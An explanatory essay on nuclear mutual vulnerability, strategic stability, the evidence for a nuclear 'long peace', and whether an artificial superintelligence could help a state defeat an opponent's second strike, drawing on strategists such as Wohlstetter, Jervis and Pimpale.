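# Nuclear Mutual Vulnerability and Whether Artificial Superintelligence Could End It

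## What are mutual vulnerability and strategic stability?

Mutual vulnerability is the condition in which each of two nuclear states can do unacceptable damage to the other, even if the other strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union became mutually vulnerable during the 1960s, and the United States and Russia remain so today. Neither can shield its cities from the other's missiles, so each relies on the other knowing that an attack would lead to the destruction of the attacker's own cities.

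This is deterrence by threat of punishment. A state can also deter by denial, by making an attack likely to fail. A burglar may be deterred by the prospect of prison, which is punishment, or by a locked door, which is denial. Denial works tolerably well against tanks but is much harder against nuclear weapons, because a state that stops nine warheads in ten may still lose a city to the tenth.

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent who has not yet used nuclear weapons, such as a Russian salvo against American bases. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with its surviving weapons, for example by an American submarine that was at sea when the salvo landed. Counterforce is attack aimed at an opponent's nuclear forces, such as a missile silo in Montana. City targeting is attack aimed at people and industry, such as those in Chicago. A first strike would normally be counterforce,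 because the attacker's main problem is retaliation. If it left the victim unable to retaliate at all, strategists would call it a splendid first strike.

Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried both kinds of targeting. In his "No Cities" speech (1962), he described the wartime goal as "destruction of the enemy's military forces, not of his civilian population." The speech caused a furor, partly because people feared that a limited nuclear war would be easier to start. McNamara soon played the idea down and made "assured destruction" the declared policy, though planning for less than all-out war continued.

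Assured destruction depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two states each have a secure second-strike capability, deterrence between them is called mutual assured destruction (MAD).

### Why survivors matter more than stockpiles

Albert Wohlstetter (1958), a RAND Corporation analyst who had studied where the US Air Force should base its bombers, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence depends on the forces a country would have left after an attack, which can be a small fraction of what it had before. He thought it was badly wrong to assume, as was common in the 1950s, that owning the bomb was enough to deter anybody, and he criticized comparisons that counted each side's forces before an attack. *Foreign Affairs* published the RAND paper in 1959.

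Wohlstetter broke the task into hurdles, all of which a country has to clear. A retaliating force has to survive the attack. Its commanders have to decide to fire and get the order to the crews, which is the job of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The weapons then have to reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy their targets despite shelters and dispersal. The country also has to be able to afford all of this in peacetime, year after year.

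A state with more warheads can have fewer left after a surprise attack. Suppose one state keeps 2,000 warheads at a handful of airfields, and a surprise attack destroys 99 per cent of them, leaving 20. Another state has 200 warheads and keeps half of them on submarines that the attacker cannot find, so it has 100 left. If the larger power added 1,000 warheads at the same airfields, 10 more would survive, whereas moving 100 of its existing warheads to hidden submarines would save about 100 more.

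Not everyone who agreed with Wohlstetter drew this lesson. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a commentary on the paper, accepted that deterrence depends on what a country would have left after an attack, but concluded that American strength had to be "overwhelming". That follows only if the extra weapons are also hard to destroy. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, questioned whether even large numbers of hardened missiles would by themselves assure a stable deterrent.

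Britain has a small nuclear force that relies almost wholly on hiding. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the British stockpile at about 225 warheads. At any given time, one submarine is at sea with about 40 of them. An attacker that destroyed every other British warhead could still face retaliation from that submarine.

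Whether 40 are enough depends on what the attacker's leaders would find unbearable, which nobody can measure. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, McNamara defined assured destruction as the capability to destroy the Soviet Union and Communist China "as viable societies", even after a well-planned surprise attack. In a 1964 memorandum, also in the National Security Archive, he set the level for the Soviet Union at 25 per cent of the population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of industrial capacity. He admitted there that the question had no precise answer and offered the figures as a reasonable assumption.

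The criterion changed over time. *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023) notes that an earlier version also counted 150 cities. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, the standard was initially 25 to 30 per cent of the population and two-thirds of industry, and later 20 to 25 per cent and half. In his 1967 speech "Mutual Deterrence", McNamara told the public that 400 delivered weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Those weapons averaged more than a megaton (the explosive force of a million tons of TNT) each. Most American submarine warheads today yield 90 kilotons, less than a tenth of that, so the figure of 400 does not apply directly to them.

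These percentages had some use in deciding when to stop buying missiles, but there was very little evidence that they described what deterred Moscow. Arms Control Wonk quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, as saying that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a number Congress would accept as large enough, while the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. Payne objects instead that deliberately threatening civilians is a dangerous relic of the Cold War.

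How completely an attacker must prevent retaliation depends on the threshold for deterrence. If it takes 400 delivered warheads to deter a leader, that leader could attack even expecting quite a few to get through. The attacker would have to stop every warhead if the prospect of losing one city is enough to deter. Damage limitation is the policy of reducing, without eliminating, the harm an opponent's retaliation could do. McNamara was willing to fund some of it, but in his *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson he rejected the more ambitious aim of keeping American deaths very low against the heaviest possible Soviet attack, however Moscow changed its forces, because it would be very expensive and was probably infeasible.

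### Strategic stability

Strategic stability between nuclear states has two parts, crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability, as Cameron (2025) defined it in *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of arms control at the end of the Cold War, means that neither side has much reason to attack first when tensions run high. Arms-race stability means that neither has much reason to compete in building weapons. Mutual vulnerability is supposed to provide both. If a first strike cannot prevent devastating retaliation, neither side has much reason to launch one or to buy the extra weapons for it.

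A large arsenal does not guarantee crisis stability. Suppose two states each have ten missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads reliably destroy one silo. Whichever state fires first can use two missiles to destroy all ten of its opponent's, and it will have 80 warheads left while its opponent has none. If each missile carries only one warhead, destroying ten silos still takes 20 warheads, but the attacker has only ten. Firing all of them would destroy five silos, leaving the victim with five missiles and the attacker with none.

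With ten warheads per missile, each leader has a reason to fire early, if only from fear that the other will. Specialists therefore worry about MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Kristensen and Korda write that MIRVs are widely regarded as one of the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy. A state with vulnerable silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing in retaliation after sensors indicate an attack but before the warheads land. This prevents the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaves very little time to check whether the warning is correct.

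Arms-race stability can fail even when nobody wants a war. If one state builds better missile defences, its rival may need more warheads to keep the same ability to retaliate, and the first state then sees a build-up. There is no arms-race stability in 2026, because all nine nuclear states are strengthening their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda suggest that the most important reason may be that each state wants to keep a secure second strike as its adversaries' offences and defences improve.

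The three largest nuclear powers all use the phrase "strategic stability", but with slightly different meanings. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) distinguished three senses. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is a world in which states live together peacefully. The United States used the phrase most consistently, usually in the narrowest sense.

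Even in the United States, "strategic stability" has no agreed contemporary meaning, according to Keith Payne and Michaela Dodge, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2021). Cameron objects that American negotiators talked about stability while their government kept competing, especially in high-technology counterforce weapons.

The Soviet Union once agreed to a definition close to the narrow one. The *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990) called for agreements that would improve survivability, remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and set an appropriate relationship between offences and defences. Arbatov (2022) writes in *Updating the concept of strategic stability* that negotiators wanted the concept to replace "equality and equal security", the vaguer formula of the 1970s. Russian usage has since widened. Dmitri Trenin, writing for the Carnegie Endowment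 (2019), wanted the definition to cover ways to prevent any military confrontation between nuclear states, along with regional rivalries and restraint in doctrine. PONARS Eurasia's *Smoke & Mirrors* called the reasons for abandoning the classic definition disingenuous.

China also defines strategic stability broadly. In a joint statement in June 2016, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin called the purely nuclear definition too narrow and included military alliances, missile defence and the general conduct of states. China says the purpose of its own arsenal is limited to deterring others from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against it, and it promises never to use them first. Participants at a Carnegie Endowment workshop on US–China relations generally agreed that the United States is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation, but they disagreed about why stability in the region was fragile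 and what would repair it.

An American official who says "strategic stability" may be thinking about warheads and silos while a Chinese counterpart is thinking about American alliances, so the two could endorse the same sentence without agreeing on what it means. On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen and committed to "maintaining strategic stability and international security". The declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), defines neither term. Perkovich, in *Engaging China*, thinks such concepts can help significantly if both governments interpret them the same way, or if their leaders at least understand how the interpretations differ.

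### Nuclear forces in 2026

Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count since updated, puts the peak at roughly 70,300 in 1986. The total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, while the number available for use is rising.

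The figures below are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. A silo is a hardened underground launch tube. A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a nuclear missile and survives by moving and hiding. Except for Israel's, the submarines are SSBNs, which carry nuclear ballistic missiles.

| State | Land-based missile launchers | Submarines | Bombers and other nuclear-capable aircraft | Warheads in stockpile |
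|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 324, silo and mobile together | 13 | 60 | 4,400 |
| United States | 400, all silos | 14 | 65 | 3,700 |
| China | 343 silos, 432 mobile | 6 | 20 | 620 |
| France | none | 4 | 50 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | none | 4 | none | 225 |
| India | 88, mobile | 3 | 48 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 126, mobile | none | 36 | 170 |
| Israel | 50 | 5, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | 50 | 90 |
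| North Korea | 150 or more, many types uncounted | none operational | none known | 60 |

For Russia and the United States, the table counts only long-range bombers as aircraft, although their stockpiles also include shorter-range weapons, about 1,800 of them Russian. China's silo count includes silos that may be empty. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields, which have room for about 320. Only a third of China's 300 DF-26 mobile launchers have a nuclear role. The Israeli and North Korean rows are largely informed guesses.

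These forces differ in how they might survive an attack. Silos cannot move, and an adversary with satellites knows where they are. Bombers are safe in the air but exposed on the ground. In 2025, Ukrainian drones hit several Russian bombers at their bases, reducing the fleet from about 67 to about 60. Wohlstetter worried about roughly this danger, though the drones were much cheaper than the weapons he had in mind. Submarines are the hardest to find, and they carry about 970 of the roughly 1,370 warheads that the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles.

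No treaty now limits any of these arsenals. New START, the last agreement that capped American and Russian long-range forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Good Authority, *Good to Know*).

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reported that Russia had offered to respect the limits for one more year, though without verification. Liang (2026) wrote in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the deadline passed without an American response. The United States argued that the world had changed. RFE/RL quoted Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as saying the day after the deadline that a treaty with "only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate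 in 2026".

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the Arms Control Association criticized the continued lack of bilateral or trilateral negotiations in December.

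Because the treaty has lapsed, the United States and Russia can put stored warheads back on existing missiles. For instance, 200 of the American silo missiles carry one warhead each and could carry up to three. The treaty's official declarations have also stopped, so outsiders, including Kristensen and Korda, now work from less reliable information.

### Artificial superintelligence

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work, including research, engineering and hacking. No such system exists as of December 2026. The strongest current systems outperform experts in parts of mathematics and programming, and they can carry out long technical tasks with little help. But a system that solves a research problem may fail at something a child finds easy, and people still direct much of AI's work. An ASI would outperform the best human specialists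 in almost every area, including planning projects and noticing its own mistakes.

Nuclear forces already use some AI, but in a much more limited role. Kristensen and Korda report the prevailing assumption that it mainly supports maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces. Secrecy makes this hard to check, but analysts do not think AI has a main role in launch authority, targeting or advising leaders in a crisis.

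The definition of ASI covers only cognitive ability. A state that switched on such a system would at first have the same satellites, sonar, interceptors and factories as before. Finding a flaw in an opponent's software is almost entirely cognitive work, and a superhuman system might do it in hours. But following a dozen submarines across an ocean also requires sensors, which people or machines would have to build and place in the water.

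## Has mutual vulnerability kept the great powers from war?

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, although they spent four decades preparing to. The historian John Lewis Gaddis named this period the "long peace" in a 1986 article. International Policy Digest quotes him as calling it "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century. E-International Relations notes that he used "peace" to mean the stability of the system, and that he acknowledged the period's many limited wars, revolutions and civil wars.

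Ending mutual vulnerability would remove the main obstacle to a great-power war if that vulnerability produced the long peace, but it might matter much less if the peace has other causes.

### The case that it did

The argument that mutual vulnerability has kept the great powers from war, which the political scientist Robert Jervis developed in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), starts from the claim that nuclear war became unwinnable. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's armed forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so winning protected the winner, and war was ruinous mostly for the loser. When both sides have a second-strike capability, the losing side can still destroy the winning side.

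For mutual vulnerability to prevent war, leaders also had to recognize it. Kenneth Waltz, who thought the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer, argued that this took no great wisdom. A government planning a conventional war has to guess how the fighting will go, and it may be too optimistic, as several were in 1914. But when the opponent has nuclear weapons, a government can badly misjudge how many warheads would get through and still correctly conclude that it should not attack.

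Finally, leaders had to stop short of war in crises, which the theory has difficulty explaining because a threat to start a nuclear war that would destroy one's own country is hard to believe. If Soviet leaders had been sure that Washington would never destroy the world over West Berlin, they could have taken the city. Jervis, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, answered that nobody fully controls a war once it starts. Officers exceed their orders and radars give false alarms, so even a small clash carries some risk of a nuclear exchange that neither government wants.

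On this view, the side that cares more about the issue tends to prevail because it will take more risk. Sam Winter-Levy, a Carnegie Endowment fellow interviewed by 80,000 Hours, described this as a "balance of nerves" replacing the balance of power. For example, he said, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage on matters that Russia considers vital.

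The broad pattern of wars fits the theory, since nuclear states fought often but very rarely against each other. Steward (2017), in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, calculated that nuclear states took part in 19.8 per cent of the world's wars after 1946, though they made up under 4 per cent of its countries on average. Only one of those wars, a short one between India and Pakistan in 1999, had nuclear states on both sides.

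### Other reasons for peace

John Mueller argued in 1988 that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to the peace between the superpowers. In his view, the Second World War had already taught both sides that another such war would be a catastrophe. Both had won that war and had much to lose, and Soviet leaders expected to gain more from revolutions abroad than from invading Western Europe. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and another conventional world war to a jump from a fifth-floor one. The higher jump is more frightening, but sensible people avoid both. In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, Mueller (2020) still considered a growing aversion to war the main reason international war had declined.

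One objection to Mueller's argument is that the First World War was also a vivid lesson in how destructive war could be, yet it did not prevent the Second. Mueller replied that the European war of 1939 would not have happened without Hitler. Jervis objected that a government starting a conventional war can hope to win and be spared the worst, or to stop if things go badly. Governments have often taken that gamble, but nuclear war offers much less room for such hopes. Jervis's argument seems stronger, though Mueller is probably right that neither superpower was looking for a war.

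Some pairs of nuclear states have little to fight about, regardless of mutual vulnerability. Jervis (2004), in *Theories of War in an Era of Leading-Power Peace*, described the United States, Western Europe and Japan as a security community, a group of countries among which war is unthinkable. That explains the peace between Britain and France, but not the peace between Washington and Moscow.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald proposed that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons developed after 1945 and restrained American leaders. Her best evidence comes from wars against opponents that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as Iraq in 1991, because mutual vulnerability cannot explain restraint there. It is doubtful how firm the taboo is. In a survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017), a majority of Americans approved of a nuclear strike on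 an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers.

The taboo against using nuclear weapons explains why nobody used the bomb, but not why the great powers did not fight each other. If leaders had fully trusted the taboo to hold, a conventional war in Europe would have looked safer to them.

### Luck

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and American nuclear forces went to the alert level just below the one for imminent nuclear war. His top military advisers urged an invasion. Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

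The second famous near miss was a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled an American missile launch, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported a malfunction, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the sensors. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so it is hard to say how close the incident came to causing a war. But the false alarm came at a dangerous time, less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner.

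The Cuban missile crisis is evidence that deterrence works, because two leaders contemplated nuclear war and backed away, but also that luck mattered, because an invasion might have started a nuclear war before either leader could stop it. These explanations are compatible, since the danger that made the leaders cautious could also have caused a war. According to Jervis, leaders were cautious because they feared losing control, and this fear was useful only because the danger was real.

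Surviving a few crises is weak evidence of how dangerous they were. Steward counts three that could plausibly have ended in nuclear war: the Cuban missile crisis, the 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, and the India–Pakistan war of 1999. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending that way, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all three was 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it was still 34 per cent. The number of years without a nuclear war is also weak evidence of how high the risk has been. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of having had no nuclear war by now would be 46 per cent.

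### Do pairs of nuclear states fight less?

With so few crises to study, some political scientists turned to large data sets. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) compared pairs of states year by year, such as India and Pakistan in 1995. After controlling for other influences on war, he found that the odds of war fell steeply when both states had nuclear weapons but rose when only one did.

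Rauchhaus's estimate of how much less likely war is between nuclear states was far too large. Steward reports that its 95 per cent confidence interval put non-nuclear pairs at between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than nuclear pairs. The data contained no wars between two nuclear states, a problem statisticians call separation. When a group has no wars, the best-fitting odds ratio is infinite, and software that does not correct for this may report a huge, meaningless number.

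Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found the mistake when they tried to reproduce the result. They attributed it to a computational error that had exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million (Bell and Miller 2013). *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), their new analysis, used a correction that keeps the estimate finite. It found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs.

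The direction of their estimate depends on whether it includes the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. The death toll was close to the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, so a difference of around 100 deaths decides whether the war counts. Steward reports that without Kargil, non-nuclear pairs were 1.6 times as likely to go to war as nuclear pairs, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 30. With Kargil, they were about half as likely, with an interval from 0.08 to 3.

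This result leaves open whether nuclear weapons deter, because there are too few cases. An interval that reaches 30 is compatible with a very powerful deterrent effect, and one that begins at 0.09 is compatible with nuclear weapons making war much more likely. In *No paradox here*, Bailo and Goldsmith counted 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010, which supplied 1,115 yearly observations, compared with more than 513,000 from non-nuclear pairs.

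Many of the comparisons are also fairly pointless. Relations between Tanzania and Turkey do not show how the superpowers would have behaved without the bomb, and France and Britain would probably have stayed at peace anyway. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, similarly objected that Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners relied heavily on including every pair of states in the world.

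### Is the long peace longer than chance would allow?

Other researchers asked whether the absence of great-power war after 1945 was unusual enough to need an explanation, nuclear or otherwise. Jack Levy estimated that, at the rate of the previous five centuries, 44 years without a great-power war had a probability of about 0.005. In *The Long Peace*, Siverson and Ward (2002) argued that it was not unusual. Among pairs of major powers since 1816, they found that about a third of peaceful years fell into unbroken runs of 42 years. They also noted that American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, and that the United States and Russia had never been at war before 1945 either.

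Their one-third does not really correct Levy's figure, because two given powers can stay at peace more easily than all of them can at once. Siverson and Ward's comparison with the nineteenth century is more informative. Between 1871 and 1913 there were on average about 20 pairs of major powers that could have fought, compared with 12 between 1947 and 2000. Yet that earlier period, before nuclear weapons existed, was also largely peaceful apart from the Russo-Japanese War.

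How unusual the record since 1945 looks depends on which wars are counted. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), counted about two system-wide wars per century, or a 2 per cent chance each year. At that rate, the chance of having none from 1945 to 2026 is 19 per cent, and it would take about 150 years for the chance to fall below 5 per cent. Steven Pinker, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), counted all wars between great powers since 1495, including many smaller ones, and put the chance of a 65-year stretch with only one such war at one in a thousand. Early modern great powers fought much more often than later ones, so starting in 1495 makes the recent peace look especially remarkable, though Pinker also reported very low probabilities with a baseline starting in 1815.

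Death tolls are even harder to work with because a few enormous wars dominate them. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrated this by imagining that Americans' heights followed the same kind of distribution. If the average stayed the same, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long run of small wars is therefore weak evidence about the size of the next one.

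Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6 years before 1940 and every 13 years afterwards. He then simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting dates and assigning death tolls at random from the historical record. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as free of large wars as the real one. The post-war pattern would have to continue for roughly another century to become statistically significant.

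Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from 565 conflicts, including civil wars, over two thousand years. Those that killed more than 5 million people were on average 93 years apart, so a gap of 60 or 70 years was not evidence for or against a change. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check*, also found no decline using the raw sizes of wars.

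*Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed for lopsided data such as war deaths and detected changes, including one around 1910 and another around 1950. Braumoeller found no long-term decline in war, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war* (2019), except that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. He attributed peace within groups such as the Western alliance to the international order their members shared.

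This evidence doesn't establish whether nuclear weapons kept the great powers from war. Clauset's data include wars that nobody expected American or Soviet missiles to prevent, such as the Iran-Iraq War, so nuclear weapons could have kept the superpowers from fighting each other while war in general continued at its old rate. The change around 1950 fits the end of the world wars and the founding of NATO just as well as it fits the arrival of nuclear weapons.

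### The stability-instability paradox

If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a small war. Glenn Snyder described this idea in 1965, and specialists call it the stability-instability paradox. Jervis doubted that it would be so simple, because a small war might escalate. The level of violence between two nuclear rivals therefore depends on how confident they are that they can keep a war limited.

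India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The following year, Pakistani soldiers, some posing as militants, occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India attacked the positions from the air and on the ground but did not cross the line. NPEC's *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation* credits the United States with an important role in preventing escalation.

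Pakistan seems to have been able to attack at Kargil because its nuclear weapons discouraged India from responding with its larger army, but scholars disagree about why India held back. Bailo and Goldsmith quote Paul Kapur, who cited the Indian army chief's explanation that leaders wanted international support, and Sumit Ganguly, who thought Indian leaders mainly feared Pakistan's arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

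India was much less restrained in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir the month before, and India blamed Pakistan. The two countries exchanged air, missile and drone attacks for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Perry World House (2026), a policy institute, notes that India struck deep inside Pakistan and calls the fighting a rare case of conventional conflict between nuclear powers. India's leaders evidently thought they could do things that their predecessors had avoided in 1999. They may have been right, but we can't tell from a four-day war that ended well how much further they could have gone.

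Bailo and Goldsmith tested the paradox by building an artificial comparison for each of three nuclear pairs. For India and Pakistan, they combined other hostile pairs whose earlier conflicts had followed a similar pattern, with Egypt–Israel and Greece–Turkey making up almost 90 per cent of the mixture. Conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above this comparison after 1990, when they judge Pakistan to have become a nuclear power. They found no such rise for China and India or for the United States and North Korea, although they had only four years of data after North Korea's first nuclear explosion.

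Results elsewhere are mixed. Bell and Miller found little sign of the paradox once they accounted for how often each pair had fought before it had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) supported the paradox with a formal model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when either side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) argued that earlier studies had missed indirect conflicts, and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in them. That fits the Cold War fairly well, since the superpowers armed opposing sides in Angola and Afghanistan rather than fight each other.

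### Did the superpowers ever accept it?

The arms race continued for two decades after both sides could retaliate, though it should have wound down if everybody knew war was unwinnable. Jervis and others attribute this mainly to confused strategy and the interests of military bureaucracies. A newer group of historians and political scientists thinks the superpowers had sensible reasons to keep competing.

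Brendan Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), used declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American officials kept looking for an advantage. In arms talks, they tried to cap the number of Soviet missiles while protecting America's lead in technology. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), argued that the ability to retaliate is hard to achieve and can be lost as weapons and sensors improve. Governments that understood this would keep competing, if only to avoid falling behind.

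Much of the Cold War record supports them. *History, Strategy, and Technology* (Long, 2026) describes the Soviet long-range force of 1962 as small and badly exposed to attack. The force became much more survivable by the end of the decade, but American dominance under the sea began to erode only at the very end of the Cold War. Winter-Levy attributed that dominance partly to Soviet submarines being noisier than American ones and having to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic.

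This is a serious problem for the claim that leaders accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent, but less of one for the claim that it kept them from war. An American president could pay for better ways to find Soviet submarines while believing that a war that year would be a disaster. Green, Lieber and Press themselves accept that major war between nuclear states has been unlikely, and Lieber and Press credit nuclear weapons with helping to prevent it.

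### How much of the peace to credit to mutual vulnerability

Nuclear weapons probably made a war between the superpowers less likely. The best evidence is how leaders behaved in crises, above all in 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev each gave something up to avoid a war. The statistical studies don't confirm this, but they provide little evidence against it. Nobody can say how large the effect was, and there was enough luck in the near misses that 81 years without a nuclear war is weak evidence that mutual vulnerability is safe.

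The evidence that mutual vulnerability in particular prevented war is weaker than the evidence that fear of nuclear weapons in general did. The superpowers also avoided war in the 1950s, before the Soviet Union had a secure second strike, and in the late 1940s, when it had no usable nuclear force. If Long is right that the United States might have destroyed most of the Soviet force in 1962, a modest chance of losing a few cities was enough to make Kennedy very cautious. Steward disagrees and thinks the Soviet Union could already retaliate by then.

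War would therefore not necessarily break out if one side escaped mutual vulnerability. Distance, the losses a conventional war would bring and a general dislike of fighting would still restrain the great powers to some extent. But every crisis between Washington and Moscow since 1949 has taken place under the fear of nuclear retaliation, so those other restraints have never been tested on their own.

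## What must an attacker do to escape retaliation?

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to escape retaliation. An attacker could destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before they fire (a splendid first strike). It could disable the opponent's NC3 so that no order to retaliate gets through. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the opponent launches. These correspond to three of the hurdles on Wohlstetter's list.

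Wohlstetter's list also included the decision to fire. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, considers how an attacker might prevent that decision. A state with a huge technological lead could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, or manipulate the leaders who would have to start one. This would be risky because nobody can predict which demand would provoke a nuclear response, and a leader might tolerate many demands and then overreact to a minor provocation.

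Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, broke the task into six requirements that an attacker must meet simultaneously:

1. Prevent launch on warning, by disabling it or by using weapons that arrive too quickly.
2. Find and destroy the submarines.
3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all the silos, which takes almost a direct hit.
5. Stop any missiles that survive.
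6. Overcome the nuclear taboo.

The attacks must all land within minutes of each other, which makes this much harder than six separate tasks. A land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. An attacker that sank the submarines first would alert the silo crews, who can fire faster than anyone else, and one that struck the silos first would alert the submarines.

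An attacker doesn't strictly need every item on the list. Missile defence can make up for an incomplete strike, as Pimpale notes, and the taboo limits what an attacker is willing to do rather than what it can do. The list also omits bombers, but this makes little difference against Russia. Podvig writes in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) that neither the Soviet nor the Russian military ever assumed its bombers would survive an attack.

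### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose an opponent has three submarines at sea and 40 mobile launchers in the field. The attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 97 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is the product of all 43 probabilities:

0.95³ × 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.857 × 0.296 ≈ 0.25

So an attack expected to destroy nearly every target still has about a three in four chance of leaving at least one. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 43, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9998 against each one, or less than one failure in 4,000 attempts. The defender can also lower the attacker's odds by adding targets. With 80 launchers instead of 40, the chance of destroying every target falls from 25 per cent to between 7 and 8 per cent.

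Independence is a strong assumption. If the attacks on the submarines can fail for a shared reason, complete success and complete failure both become more likely. Suppose the attacker finds all three submarines by one method, which works on all of them 95 per cent of the time and otherwise on none. The chance of destroying all three is then 95 per cent, instead of 86 per cent if the outcomes were independent. But the chance that all three survive rises from one in 8,000 to one in 20.

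Correlation can also lower the chance of a clean sweep. An attacker might have slightly too few drones to watch 40 launchers, so that following one means losing track of another. It could then miss one or two every time and still destroy 97 per cent of them on average. The same 43 probabilities are compatible with any chance of a clean sweep from zero to 95 per cent, depending on how the failures are related.

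In practice, the failures would probably share many causes, since the attacker would rely on the same satellites, software and intelligence throughout. The attacker would also have to guess the probabilities of failure because, as Winter-Levy pointed out, nobody can rehearse a strike against every one of an opponent's submarines.

The scale of retaliation also depends on which weapons survive. A mobile launcher may carry a single warhead, but Winter-Levy said that a submarine could carry as many as 200, so one surviving submarine would probably be enough to make victory meaningless.

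### How partial success on one route helps the others

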